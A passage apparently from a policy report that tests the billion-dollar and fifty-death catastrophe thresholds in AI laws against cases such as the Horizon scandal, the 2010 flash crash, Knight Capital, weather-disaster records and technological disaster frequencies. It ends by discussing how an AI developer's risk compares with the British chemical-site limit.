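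The software did harm mainly because of how the Post Office used it. Subpostmasters ran most branches as independent businesses, and their contracts made them responsible for shortfalls. The Post Office insisted that Horizon was reliable, and English courts presumed that computers worked properly unless someone showed otherwise. Many subpostmasters paid the false shortfalls from their own savings. Courts convicted more than 900 people on evidence from the system, and Parliament overturned most of those convictions in 2024.

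By June 2025 the government had paid over £1 billion in compensation to more than 7,000 people and had set aside £1.8 billion. The public inquiry's first report, published a month later, found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal, which is far below the fifty-casualty line.

The cash that subpostmasters handed over was clearly a loss of property, unlike most of the Phoenix money. Nobody has published a reliable total, but 7,000 people would have had to lose an average of about £106,000 each for it to reach a billion dollars. Some lost at least that much, counting their homes and businesses, but the average was probably lower.

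Phoenix and Horizon also fail the single-incident test. Each pay error or false shortfall was a separate event, and each Horizon prosecution required a new human decision. The harm accumulated over years, as it did with GM's ignition switch. Even if all the errors from one system counted as a single incident, either case would clearly cross the dollar line only if measured by total cost.

### Outages and cyberattacks

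A cloud outage is easier to count as one incident, but its cost is harder to measure. Microsoft 365 failed for many customers on November 12–14, 2026, after an error during a network upgrade. Claims Journal's *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M* (2026) collects the estimates. The analytics firm CyberCube expects insured losses below $100 million, with an upper limit of $350 million. The ratings agency Morningstar DBRS puts them at $300 million to $500 million, and the broker Acrisure at $700 million. For an Amazon Web Services outage in October 2025, CyberCube alone gave a range of $38 million to $581 million, Claims Journal reported.

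Insured losses are usually smaller than direct economic loss or total cost, because some policies cover attacks but not technical failures, and many pay only after the first eight to 12 hours of an outage. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* includes an estimate that the July 2024 CrowdStrike outage, caused by a faulty security update, cost Fortune 500 companies about $5.4 billion directly. Insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of that, according to the same estimate. At that ratio, the Microsoft estimates would imply direct losses of $500 million to $7 billion. The high end is doubtful, because CyberCube found few reports of lost revenue and most people could switch to other ways of communicating. Property loss was probably close to zero, since nobody reported damaged data.

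Cyberattacks have caused larger losses. The White House estimated the worldwide damage from NotPetya, malware released in June 2017, at about $10 billion. NotPetya permanently scrambled data, which is easier to count as property damage than an ordinary outage. The drug company Merck alone claimed $1.4 billion under its property insurance, although part of that was probably for interrupted business. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy about £1.9 billion, according to the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that assesses such attacks. Nearly all of that was lost production and sales at the company, its suppliers and its dealers. The attack therefore crosses the billion-dollar line if the law counts direct economic loss, but almost certainly not if it counts only property loss.

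### The flash crash of May 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, about $1 trillion of value disappeared from the US stock market and most of it came back within the hour. Staff of two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated and published a joint report that September. This was their account:

1. Share prices were already down by more than 4% that day, partly because of bad economic news from Europe.
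2. At 2:32 p.m. an investment fund began selling 75,000 "E-mini" contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These are futures contracts whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. The fund used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "regardless of price or time", according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.
3. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster, as FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* explains.
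4. Buyers withdrew. By 2:45:28 there were offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number that morning, according to a passage from the official report in *The Flash Crash*.
5. The exchange's own software then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover.
6. Individual shares kept falling. Many trading firms' systems had paused automatically, and some firms stopped trading altogether, according to SIFMA (2020), a trade association for the securities industry. With almost no real offers left, some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000.
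7. By about 3 p.m. enough firms had returned for most shares to trade at normal prices again.

CNNMoney (2010) reported that the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points before recovering much of the loss. The exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40 p.m.

The fund's order was not the only cause. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, said there was "no one culprit". In 2016 a British trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty to manipulating the E-mini market that day with large orders that he meant to cancel. But the feedback in step 3 could have happened without manipulation. The program treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales, but much of that volume was the same contracts changing hands repeatedly.

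### Why the lost trillion doesn't count

Under the AI laws' equity rule, the trillion-dollar fall in share values counts as zero. The rule applies however large the fall is and whether or not prices recover. In this case, prices recovered almost fully within an hour, so investors who kept their shares lost little.

People who sold during the crash lost money permanently. Suppose someone sold 100 shares at $30 each, twenty minutes after they had been worth $40 each. When the price recovered to $40, the seller had $3,000 instead of shares worth $4,000, and the buyer had gained the $1,000 difference.

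Losses like this could have added up to a billion dollars. About two billion shares, worth more than $56 billion, changed hands between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. If they sold for an average of 1.8% below their 2:40 prices, sellers received about $1 billion less. The equity rule probably excludes these losses too, because they came from a fall in share prices, even though the sellers ended up with less cash. It is less clear whether the rule excludes losses on E-mini contracts, since a futures contract is not itself a share in a company.

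The case is stronger for counting cash that a trading firm loses through its own faulty software toward the billion-dollar line. On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, installed new code on seven of its eight servers but missed the last one. A signal meant to activate the new code restarted an old, unused program on the eighth server. That program no longer tracked when it had filled a customer's order, so it kept trading. In 45 minutes it made about four million trades while handling just 212 customer orders. Knight was left with billions of dollars of unwanted positions and lost over $460 million getting out of them, or about $660 million in today's dollars.

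The equity rule excludes the collapse in Knight's own share price. The $460 million is different because it was the firm's money, and money in a bank account is intangible property. A lawyer for the other side could argue that the loss still came from changes in share prices. But Knight had also sold about $3 billion of shares it did not own. A firm loses money on those when prices rise, and a loss caused by rising share prices is hard to describe as a loss in the value of equity.

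A trading failure could arguably cross the dollar line even if other traders gain what the firm loses, as they did with Knight. California's law lists theft among the acts that can lead to a catastrophe, and theft transfers property without destroying it, so the line can hardly require destruction. Knight lost about $10 million a minute, and at that rate its losses would have passed a billion dollars in another 53 minutes.

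## How often weather disasters pass a billion dollars

Weather disasters that cost at least a billion dollars struck the United States about 24 times a year from 2020 to 2025. Of the 139 between January 2021 and September 2026, only 13 killed more than 50 people, and five of those 13 were heat waves that lasted for months.

The record of weather disasters has had a billion-dollar threshold for decades, and nobody keeps a similarly long and careful list of technological disasters that cost that much. The weather record does not give base rates for technological disasters, but it is useful for judging what kinds of events cost a billion dollars and how growth in prices and wealth changes which events reach a fixed threshold.

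### From NOAA to Climate Central

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) began publishing its list of billion-dollar weather disasters in the late 1990s. The list goes back to 1980 because most of its data sources begin in that decade. NOAA did not adjust losses for inflation at first, so rising prices alone pushed more disasters over the line. It began adjusting them in 2011, after critics called the list misleading.

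NOAA stopped its billion-dollar disaster database project in May 2025. FOX Weather's *Billion-dollar disaster database gets new life with Climate Central* quotes the agency's reasons as "evolving priorities, statutory mandates and staffing changes". The nonprofit Climate Central relaunched the database that October under Adam Smith, who had been its lead scientist at NOAA for 15 years. Climate Central's *U.S. Billion-Dollar Weather and Climate Disasters* now lists 453 disasters from 1980 to September 2026, which together killed about 17,200 people and cost more than $3.2 trillion.

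### What the billion dollars includes

The database estimates the costs that people would have avoided if the disaster had not happened. These costs include more than the "damage to, or loss of, property" in the AI laws.

| Cost | In the database? | Property loss under the AI laws? |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings, contents, vehicles, roads and power equipment | Yes | Yes |
| Destroyed crops, livestock and timber | Yes | Yes |
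| Business interruption and loss of the use of a home | Yes | Probably not |
| Fighting wildfires | Yes | Probably not |
| Damage to nature | No | Depends on whether nature counts as property |
| Medical care | No | No |
| Supply-chain losses elsewhere | No | Probably not |

The database therefore measures something close to direct economic loss. The difference between that and property loss hardly matters for a $60 billion hurricane, but many disasters barely pass a billion dollars. Of the 45 since January 2025, 16 cost $1.2 billion or less. For any of these, if a sixth of the cost was for lost business or anything else besides property, the property loss was no more than a billion dollars.

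Estimates can also change by more than that. In July 2026, Climate Central's *Mid-2026 Update* (2026) put a week of April storms at $6.8 billion, but the database now gives $7.8 billion.

### Where one weather disaster ends

Those April storms count as one disaster, although they included 99 tornadoes and several rounds of hail and wind from Texas to Ohio over seven days. Under the rule used here for technological disasters, one storm system might be a single incident, but a week of separate storms probably would not be. A year-long drought is even harder to call a single incident.

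When Climate Central counted billion-dollar wildfires individually instead of by season, the count rose from 24 to 31, including one fire from 2026. Their total cost fell from $221 billion to about $186 billion, Claims Journal reports, because many smaller fires did not reach a billion dollars on their own.

Nobody has done the same for severe storms, which make up about half of the list. Splitting an outbreak might produce several billion-dollar disasters or none, depending on its size, so the database's yearly count is only a rough guide to how often single incidents cause a billion dollars of damage.

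### The rising count

The table uses figures from Climate Central's *Summary Statistics*, which still combine each season's fires. Costs are adjusted for inflation.

| Period | Disasters | Per year | Average cost | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–1989 | 33 | 3.3 | $6.9 billion | 91 |
| 1990–1999 | 57 | 5.7 | $6.1 billion | 54 |
| 2000–2009 | 67 | 6.7 | $9.6 billion | 46 |
| 2010–2019 | 131 | 13.1 | $7.8 billion | 40 |
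| 2020–2025 | 138 | 23.0 | $6.4 billion | 20 |

Counting the fires separately raises the total for 2020–2025 to 145, or about 24 a year. There were 21 in the first nine months of 2026.

Climate Central originally counted 23 disasters for 2025, or 24 with the two big Los Angeles fires listed separately. It puts the average time between disasters that year at ten days, although 23 disasters spread evenly over a year would come every 16 days. The ten-day figure evidently measures the gaps between disasters, and most of that year's were bunched together in spring and summer.

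The average disaster in the 2020s cost about as much as one in the 1980s but killed less than a quarter as many people, so a billion-dollar loss is now a weaker sign that many people died.

### Why most miss the casualty line

According to Climate Central's July count, 12 disasters killed at least 183 people in the first half of 2026. A January winter storm killed 171 of them, and the other 11 disasters killed 12. None of the nine disasters added since killed more than seven people, although Climate Central has not yet counted the year's heat deaths.

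The database's individual entries show the same pattern in earlier years:

| Year | Disasters | Over 50 deaths | Which ones (deaths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 22 | 4 | February winter storm (262); western drought and heat (229); Hurricane Ida (96); December tornadoes (93) |
| 2022 | 18 | 3 | Hurricane Ian (152); drought and heat (136); December winter storm (87) |
| 2023 | 28 | 2 | Drought and heat (247); Lahaina fire (102) |
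| 2024 | 26 | 2 | Hurricane Helene (219); drought and heat (136) |
| 2025 | 24 | 1 | Drought and heat (89) |
| 2026, to September | 21 | 1 | January winter storm (171) |

That is 13 out of 139, or about one in eleven. Excluding droughts and heat waves, which are closer to accumulated harm than to a single incident, it is eight out of 133. Two of those eight, the Lahaina fire and the February 2021 storm known as Uri, also involved failures of electrical equipment or the power grid.

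A few more disasters would cross the casualty line if serious injuries were counted. Four others killed between 41 and 46 people, so each would need at most ten serious injuries to cross it. A tornado outbreak in May 2024 killed 16 people, but one of its tornadoes injured at least 100.

Deaths and costs vary widely by type of weather. Since 1980, severe storms on the list have killed an average of about ten people and cost an average of $2.6 billion each. Many do their damage through hail, which can ruin thousands of roofs and cars while people shelter indoors. Hurricanes and tropical storms on the list have killed an average of 108 people and cost an average of $23.8 billion each.

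A weather disaster can also cross the casualty line without reaching a billion dollars. Climate Central (2026) calls the July 2025 flash flood in the Texas Hill Country one of the deadliest inland floods in US history, but the flood isn't in the database because it cost less than a billion dollars. The database therefore can't be used to work out how often weather disasters kill more than 50 people, only how often billion-dollar ones do.

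### The dispute over the trend

Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist, is the best-known critic of the database. In *Scientific integrity and U.S. “Billion Dollar Disasters”* (2024), he argued that outsiders could not check NOAA's estimates and that the rising count was not evidence of worsening weather.

One of his examples is Hurricane Idalia, which hit Florida in August 2023. By mid-November, official insured losses were about $310 million. NOAA's hurricane center formerly estimated total damage by doubling insured losses, which would give about $620 million, too little to make the billion-dollar list. NOAA, however, raised the database's estimate from $2.5 billion to $3.6 billion. The gap may have a good explanation, since the insured figure came from Florida's regulator, while Idalia also flooded parts of South Carolina, and ordinary home insurance doesn't cover floods. But NOAA did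 not publish its calculation, so nobody outside the project can check.

Pielke also compared two versions of the database from about seven months apart and found that ten disasters had been added and three removed without explanation. The number of disasters costing $1 billion to $2 billion was fairly steady until 2007 and then rose sharply, which made him suspect a change in accounting.

His other main objection is that the database adjusts for inflation but not for growth. A hurricane in Florida today hits more houses, and more expensive ones, than the same hurricane would have in 1980. Pielke divided the average loss per disaster by US gross domestic product (GDP), the yearly output of the economy, and found that the ratio had fallen by about 80% since 1980.

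Blair Fix, an independent researcher, attacked that calculation in 2025 in Economics from the Top Down's *Roger Pielke Jr.’s Appallingly Bad Analysis of Billion Dollar Disasters*. Fix agrees that losses should be compared with GDP, but points out that the line for entering the database has itself been falling relative to GDP:

**Line as a share of GDP = $1 billion × price level ÷ GDP**

The database sets its billion-dollar line in one year's dollars, so the line is lower in the dollars of earlier years. Consumer prices nearly quadrupled between 1980 and 2024, while GDP grew tenfold, from about $2.9 trillion to $29 trillion. The line therefore fell from about 0.009% of GDP to 0.003%, and the database now includes disasters that, as a share of GDP, would have been too small to count in 1980.

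Suppose the same three disasters happened every year, costing 0.02%, 0.008% and 0.005% of GDP. In 1980 only the first would qualify, so the average loss would be 0.02%. In 2024 all three would qualify, and the average would be 0.011%. The average loss would fall by almost half even though the disasters stayed the same size relative to the economy.

Fix found a second problem in how Pielke adjusted for inflation. Pielke compared disaster losses adjusted with the consumer price index to GDP figures adjusted with a different index, which has risen more slowly since 1980. By Fix's figures, $10,000 from 1980 is worth $40,600 in 2025 on the first index and $33,800 on the second. Mixing the two makes a 1980 disaster look about 20% larger relative to the economy than it was.

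To avoid the moving line, Fix recounted only the disasters that cost more than about 0.008% of GDP, or roughly $2.3 billion in 2024. He also dropped the early years when the database's own line was higher. The average loss then showed no trend. The number of disasters per year still rose, and total losses rose slightly faster than GDP, though Fix says the evidence for the rise in total losses is weak.

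Fix is right about the average. A falling threshold would lower it regardless of the weather, so Pielke's 80% figure is weak evidence that disasters have become less serious. But the same effect inflates the count that Climate Central publicizes. In the example above, the number of qualifying disasters triples even though the disasters themselves don't change.

Fix's recount is better evidence that large losses have become more frequent, since it corrects for this and removes many of the smaller disasters that Pielke found suspicious. It still relies on the estimates that outsiders can't check, and Fix concedes that Pielke is right to complain about them. It also can't separate the effects of worse weather from those of more expensive property. Fix suggests that house prices rising faster than incomes could explain some of the increase. Climate Central names both causes, as it does for wildfires.

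### What inflation does to a fixed line

The database's line rises with prices. Each year, Climate Central restates old losses in current dollars and adds any disasters that have newly passed a billion. SB 53's line does not, so its real value falls:

**Real value = $1 billion ÷ (1 + inflation rate)^years**

| Yearly inflation | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
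| 2% | $820 million | $673 million | $552 million |
| 3% | $744 million | $554 million | $412 million |
| 4% | $676 million | $456 million | $308 million |

At 3% inflation, an incident 20 years from now would reach an unadjusted billion-dollar line with damage worth $554 million in today's money. Prices have roughly quadrupled since 1980, so a billion-dollar line set then and never adjusted would now be worth about $250 million in 1980 money.

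The weather record gives an idea of how many more events would meet a fixed dollar line as prices rise. Suppose a law set its line at $1.8 billion today. Of the 139 disasters since 2021, 87 cost at least that much. After 20 years of 3% inflation, $1.8 billion would be worth about $1 billion in today's money, so all 139 would qualify, an increase of 60% with no change in the disasters themselves. The increase for technological disasters could be larger or smaller, depending on how many fall just below the line.

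Even if adjusted for inflation, the billion-dollar line would fall relative to a growing economy. If the economy grew by 2% a year after inflation, the adjusted line would fall to 67% of its present share of GDP in 20 years. If inflation were also 3% a year, an unadjusted line would fall to 37%.

Legislators could tie the billion-dollar line to consumer prices, as NOAA did in 2011, or to GDP, as Fix did in his recount. A price index would keep the damage needed to cross the line roughly constant, which suits a law about harm to property. A line tied to GDP would reflect how easily the country could absorb the loss, but the damage needed to cross it would grow as the country got richer.

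## How often technological disasters kill more than fifty people

Technological disasters probably kill more than 50 people at once about 15 to 25 times a year worldwide. In the United States this happens roughly once every three to five years. Both figures are estimates because the published summaries of the main disaster databases don't give the number of events with more than 50 deaths.

### Three databases

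The Centre for Research on the Epidemiology of Disasters (CRED), at a Belgian university, runs EM-DAT, a worldwide disaster database. Under EM-DAT's *Entry Criteria*, an event qualifies if it kills at least ten people (including the missing), affects at least 100, or leads to an emergency declaration or a call for international help. EM-DAT's *General Definitions and Concepts* limits technological disasters to unintentional events, so the database should leave out bombings and shootdowns. EM-DAT divides technological disasters into transport accidents, industrial accidents, and miscellaneous accidents, such as those involving houses.

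EM-DAT lists 5,390 technological disasters for 2000–2021, or about 245 a year, according to CRED's *Technological Disasters* (2022). They killed 166,068 people, an average of 31 per disaster. Transport accidents made up 69% of the disasters. The annual number of disasters fell by about 12 a year, so a straight line fitted to the data drops from about 370 in 2000 to about 120 in 2021.

Only 1% of the technological entries in EM-DAT include a financial loss, so the database is almost useless for testing disasters against the billion-dollar line. Its miscellaneous class also includes crowd disasters that many people would not call technological, such as the 2015 stampede at Mina in Saudi Arabia, which killed about 2,000 people.

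Swiss Re's yearly list of man-made disasters has a higher threshold. A disaster qualifies if it leaves 20 people dead or missing, 50 injured or 2,000 homeless, or causes a large enough financial loss. The list includes terrorism but not war. Swiss Re counted 137 man-made disasters in 2010, 155 in 2015 (Swiss Re 2016) and 123 in 2018 (Swiss Re 2019). The latest edition, *Natural catastrophes in 2025* (2026), lists 90 for 2025, with 2,504 people dead or missing. Those 90 disasters cost about $15 billion in total, so at most 15 of them can have cost over a billion dollars.

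The Paul Scherrer Institute, a Swiss research center, keeps a database of energy accidents at every stage from mining to heating. It calls an accident severe if it kills at least five people, injures at least ten or does $5 million of damage in 1996 dollars. From 1969 to 2000 there were 1,870 energy accidents with at least five deaths, and they killed 81,258 people. About 26,000 of them died when the Banqiao and Shimantan dams in China failed in 1975. Some entries are not accidents in the usual sense, such as one for 1,000 deaths from "heating" in London in 1956, evidently caused by coal smog.

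### A direct count for 1959 to 1978

An older study makes it possible to count disasters over the casualty line directly. Coppola and Hall (1981), in *A Risk Comparison*, tabulated disasters by exact death toll for the US nuclear regulator, relying mainly on a list by the editors of Encyclopaedia Britannica. Adding up the rows of their tables gives these totals for the 20 years:

| Class | Outside the US, 10 or more deaths | Outside the US, more than 50 | US, 10 or more deaths | US, more than 50 |
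|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, including military | 366 | 128 | 154 | 43 |
| Ships | 262 | 88 | 39 | 7 |
| Road vehicles | 336 | 22 | 24 | 0 |
| Fires and explosions | 189 | 34 | 72 | 5 |
| Trains | 180 | 35 | 7 | 0 |
| Mines | 106 | 23 | 15 | 2 |
| Total | 1,439 | 330 | 311 | 57 |

The tables count the 1977 collision of two jumbo jets in the Canary Islands twice, because one jet was American and the other Dutch. Removing the duplicate leaves about 87 disasters a year worldwide with at least ten deaths and 19 a year with more than 50.

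### Frequency curves

A frequency curve, often called an FN-curve, shows how often events kill at least N people. It always slopes downward, because every event that kills at least 100 people also kills at least 50. Over a limited range, a simple formula often fits it well:

**Events with at least N deaths = events with at least 10 deaths × (10 ÷ N)^a**

The exponent *a* sets how quickly large events become rare. If it is 1, frequency falls in proportion to N, so events with at least 50 deaths are a fifth as common as events with at least ten. Suppose 200 events a year kill at least ten people, a little below EM-DAT's average number of entries:

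| Deaths | Events a year if *a* = 1 | Events a year if *a* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 200 | 200 |
| 20 or more | 100 | 71 |
| 50 or more | 40 | 18 |
| 100 or more | 20 | 6 |
| 1,000 or more | 2 | 0.2 |

Using 51 deaths instead of 50 lowers the 40 to 39 and the 18 to 17. The choice of exponent matters much more.

For 1959–1978, the fall from 87 events a year to 19 gives an exponent of about 0.9. The exponent was about 0.7 for aircraft and 1.7 for road vehicles. A crash can kill everyone on a full airliner, but few buses carry more than 50 people.

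The formula overestimates the number of very large disasters. With an exponent of 0.9, it predicts that about 27 of the disasters in those 20 years would have killed at least 1,000 people, but Coppola and Hall list only one, a shipwreck. A real curve bends downward as death tolls approach the number of people who can fit in one ship, building or mine.

### The recent worldwide number

EM-DAT's trend line reaches about 120 disasters in 2021. If each killed at least ten people, the formula gives 24 disasters with more than 50 deaths for an exponent of 1, and 10 for an exponent of 1.5.

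Another way to estimate the number of disasters that killed more than 50 people is to add up the classes. Counts exist for airliners, explosions, and building fires and collapses, but the other classes need some guesswork. CRED's figures by continent add up to 981 ship and boat disasters in 22 years, with an average of 47 deaths each. In the older count, a third of such disasters killed more than 50 people. The estimate below uses a quarter, because the average is now slightly below 50. For roads, it uses the share from the older count, about 7%, of 2,004 crashes.

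| Class | Events a year with more than 50 deaths | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|
| Ships and boats | About 11 | Estimate for 2000–2021 |
| Road vehicles | About 6 | Estimate for 2000–2021 |
| Trains and mines | About 3 | Count for 1959–1978 |
| Building fires and collapses | 2.1 | Count for 2016–2025 |
| Airliners | 1.8 | Count for 2016–2025 |
| Industrial explosions | 0.6 | Count for 2016–2025 |

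The total is about 25, but that is probably too high for today because fatal road disasters have become less common since 2000. Boat disasters are by far the largest class, though they get much less attention than airliner disasters.

Swiss Re's death total for man-made disasters in 2025 limits how many of them could have killed more than 50 people. Two airliner crashes, two industrial explosions and six building fires and collapses each killed more than 50, and together they killed about 1,100. That leaves roughly 1,400 deaths for all the other man-made disasters, so at most 27 more could have killed over 50 people each. The number of such disasters in 2025 was therefore between 10 and 37, and probably well below 37, because many of the other disasters must have killed between 20 and 50 people.

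### The United States

From 2002 to 2025, at least five technological disasters in the US each killed more than 50 people: the Station nightclub fire, the Camp Fire, the Surfside collapse, the Lahaina fire and the Potomac air collision. That is about one every five years. Adding the 2003 blackout, the 2005 New Orleans levee failures and the 2021 Texas power cuts makes eight, or one every three years.

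With so few events, chance has a large effect on the calculated rate. By Coppola and Hall's method, when a rate is calculated from five events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 percent of that figure to about twice it.

The US had almost three such disasters a year from 1959 to 1978, so they were at least eight times as common then as now. Three-quarters of them were air crashes, and safer flying explains much of the decline since. The US is also safer than the world as a whole. It has about 4% of the world's people, so at the worldwide rate it would have one of these disasters every year or two.

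### What the records miss

Databases miss more disasters in some countries and periods than in others. Spada, Burgherr and Hirschberg, who work on the Swiss energy database, analyze Chinese coal accidents separately because the figures from before 1994 are far too low. Altintas, Ataman and Ongar found in *Characteristics of Technological Disasters* (2024) that technological disasters in EM-DAT peaked between 2001 and 2010. Better record-keeping may explain part of the rise before that peak. It explains most of the rise in natural disasters in the same database, according to IntelliNews' *Number of recorded disasters up 50-fold since 1970*.

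Ferry and mining disasters are easy to miss because they often happen in remote places and involve people with no insurance. Swiss Re relies on newspapers, insurance publications and insurers' reports, so it is more likely to learn of a hotel fire in Europe than a capsized riverboat in central Africa. When a migrant boat sinks with no survivors, there may be no record. Even very deadly shipwrecks can be little known. More than 1,800 people died when the Senegalese ferry Le Joola sank in 2002, more than died on the Titanic.

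Databases are more likely to omit a disaster with 12 deaths than one with 120, which makes the frequency curve look too flat. The true exponent for 1959–1978 was therefore probably somewhat higher than 0.9.

Lists of famous cases are worse than incomplete databases for estimating frequency, because fame depends on more than the death toll. The ammonia tank that exploded in Dakar killed more people than the explosions in Toulouse, Texas City (2005) and West combined, but few people outside Senegal have heard of it.

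### The 1975 Reactor Safety Study

Frequency curves became prominent in an argument about nuclear power. NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed, compared 100 American reactors with other hazards. No US commercial reactor had yet had a serious release of radiation, so the team had to calculate the odds:

1. They listed the ways an accident could start and the safety systems that would then have to fail for the fuel to melt.
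2. They estimated how often each system fails from the failure rates of its parts, such as pumps and valves, and of its operators.
3. They combined the possible releases of radiation with different weather and numbers of people nearby, 140,000 combinations in all.

| US hazard | 100 or more deaths | 1,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Air crashes | Once in 2 years | Once in 2,000 years |
| Fires | Once in 7 years | Once in 200 years |
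| Explosions | Once in 16 years | Once in 120 years |
| Toxic gas | Once in 100 years | Once in 1,000 years |
| 100 reactors | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 1,000,000 years |

The study also estimated that each reactor had a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident causing about a billion dollars of damage outside the plant.

The comparison was unfair in at least one way, because it counted only deaths soon after the accident, and radiation can cause cancer decades later. For a one-in-a-million accident, the study predicted about 170 extra cancers a year, mostly over a few decades. Including later deaths would move the reactor curve closer to the others, though perhaps not enough to change their order.

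Critics also attacked the study's data and calculations, and the NRC partly rejected it in 1979, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The accident at Three Mile Island happened that March. The study had put the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year, which implied only about a 1% chance of a core melt in the four years after publication. The accident is a reason to doubt that estimate, though it doesn't prove it wrong. The study's reputation later recovered because it had identified weaknesses that contributed to the accident. Its method was better at finding ways a reactor could fail than at estimating the risk reliably.

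### The British limit

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, used the same kind of curve to set a limit. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) proposes treating the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is expected more than once in 5,000 years. This 50-death threshold is one death lower than the deaths-only test requires.

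The number came from a political decision about Canvey Island, on the Thames, where a cluster of industrial plants stood near people's homes. Parliament discussed studies of the danger, and after safety improvements ministers judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable. HSE turned that judgment into a general guideline.

The limit applies to one "major industrial activity", such as a single pipeline or all the chemical units one company controls at one location. If a country had 1,000 such activities, each exactly at the limit, an accident with at least 50 deaths would happen on average once every five years.

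HSE warns that the guideline may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crowd crush. The guideline is also less strict in practice than it sounds, because HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major chemical hazards, tells inspectors not to force companies to reduce a risk if the only concern is the possible number of deaths in one accident. Companies should still make cheap improvements voluntarily.

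### Which comparison suits an AI developer

At the same risk per flight, a disaster can look routine or almost impossible depending on how many flights are counted. At the recent rate of one crash with more than 50 deaths per 20.5 million flights, the world has almost two such crashes a year. An airline with a million flights a year would average one about every 20 years, and an airline with 50,000 flights a year would average one every 410 years.

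For AI, the population could be the whole industry, one developer or one model.

The disaster rate for the whole industry is the best one for a legislature to use in deciding where to set the line, because the public faces the combined risk from every developer. That rate could be compared with the yearly number of airliner crashes or chemical explosions, but it does not show whether any particular company is careful.

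A developer's own risk assessment is best done for that developer alone, because the AI laws put their duties on individual companies and a company can control only its own models. The British limit similarly applies to a single plant. But a chemical plant mainly endangers its neighbors, while a developer's models can be used worldwide, so a limit designed for one plant may be too lenient for a developer. Ten developers that each had a one-in-5,000 chance per year of causing a disaster that kills more than fifty people would together cause one about every 500 years.

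The argument for using a single model is that all its copies share the same flaws, as the 737 MAX aircraft did. A rate per use would allow fair comparison between popular and obscure models, as a rate per flight does for airlines. But there is no obvious equivalent of a flight, since one use might be a short question and another a week of unsupervised work. Developers also replace models so often that few will build up a long safety record.

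The worldwide total of 15 to 25 disasters a year covers every ferry, mine and bus, so it is a poor benchmark for the risk from any one developer. A developer with a 1% chance per year of causing more than 50 deaths would barely change that total, but its risk would be 50 times the British limit for a chemical site.
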